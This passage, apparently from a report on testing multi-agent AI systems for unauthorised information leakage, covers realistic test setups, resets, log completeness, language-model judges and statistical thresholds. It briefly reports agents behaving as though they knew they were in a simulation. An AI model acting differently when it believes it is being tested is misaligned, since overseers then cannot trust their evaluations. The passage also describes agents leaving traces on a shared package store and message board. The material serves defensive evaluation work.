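A test system that differs from the real one may give the wrong answer. Ogundoyin and Ikram ran the same 485 scenarios with the same model in eight agent frameworks, the software that coordinates the agents. Unauthorised leakage ranged from 0.29 percent in one framework to 43.4 percent in another, about 150 times as much. The tester should use the company's actual framework, services and settings. Testing on the live system is the most realistic, but planted strings may reach real reviews. Two teams can also build the test independently,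 as the Singapore and Korean institutes did, and investigate any difference in their results. But if both teams leave out the same service, they will agree and both be wrong. Baek and colleagues saw agents behave as though they knew they were in a simulation, which even an accurate copy of the real system may not prevent.

Resets between trials can hide a leak. If the tester empties the package store after every trial but the company never does, the test loses traces that would survive in daily use. A reset also destroys evidence if nobody has searched the store first. The tester should follow the company's own clearing schedule in at least some trials and copy all shared storage before each reset. In July 2026, OpenAI preserved the storage of its compromised package store when it took the store offline. A saved copy shows what agents left behind, but not who read it or how long a reply took.

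The search for the string is reliable only if the log is complete. The tester can check this by planting known strings in every kind of observation, including error messages, file names and long tool results that the logging software might cut short. If the log contains all 20 planted strings, it could still be missing up to 14 percent of such observations. Lowering that limit to 5 percent takes about 60 planted strings. The check covers only the kinds of observation that the tester thought to include. The guessing test doesn't depend on the log, because B's answer can reflect something that nobody recorded.

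Detecting paraphrased leaks requires a reader that understands meaning, usually another language model. In El Yagoubi and colleagues' comparison, adding a model as a judge raised the share of leaks found from 18 to 93 percent, but the full method also flagged 4.8 percent of harmless passages, which would mean about 19 false alarms in 400 clean runs. The tester can avoid this problem by giving the judge B's transcript and the list of topics, and asking which topic A had. If nothing leaked, the judge will be right one time in 16, however bad its judgement, so the threshold remains 37 hits. A weak judge can still miss a leak. Ogundoyin and Ikram built a filter to remove private data from agents' communications, and their detector had failed to recognise 95.5 percent of the data that still got through.

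Repeated testing makes both false alarms and missed leaks more likely. With the four kinds of trial in the table and a threshold of 37 hits in each, a system without leaks has a nearly 5 percent chance of failing at least once. Raising the threshold to 41 keeps this below 1 percent, but lowers the chance of detecting a leak that occurs in 5 percent of reviews from 88 to about 69 percent. More trials would restore that chance. Rerunning a failed test until it passes is a more dangerous mistake. A system that leaks in 5 percent of reviews passes 12 percent of the time, so in five attempts it has a 47 percent chance of passing at least once. The tester should fix the number of trials and the threshold in advance and report every attempt. Outsiders can rely on these precautions only if they can confirm that no attempts went unreported.

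Finally, a result applies only to the system as it was during the test. OpenAI rebuilt its package store on July 6, 2026, and agents had a new message board there by July 8. The company in the example should record the version of every component in the inventory and repeat the test whenever one changes. It won't know to do so if an outside provider changes a model or a cache without telling its customers. Running ten trials a day would eventually reveal such a change, but collecting another 400 trials would take 40 days.
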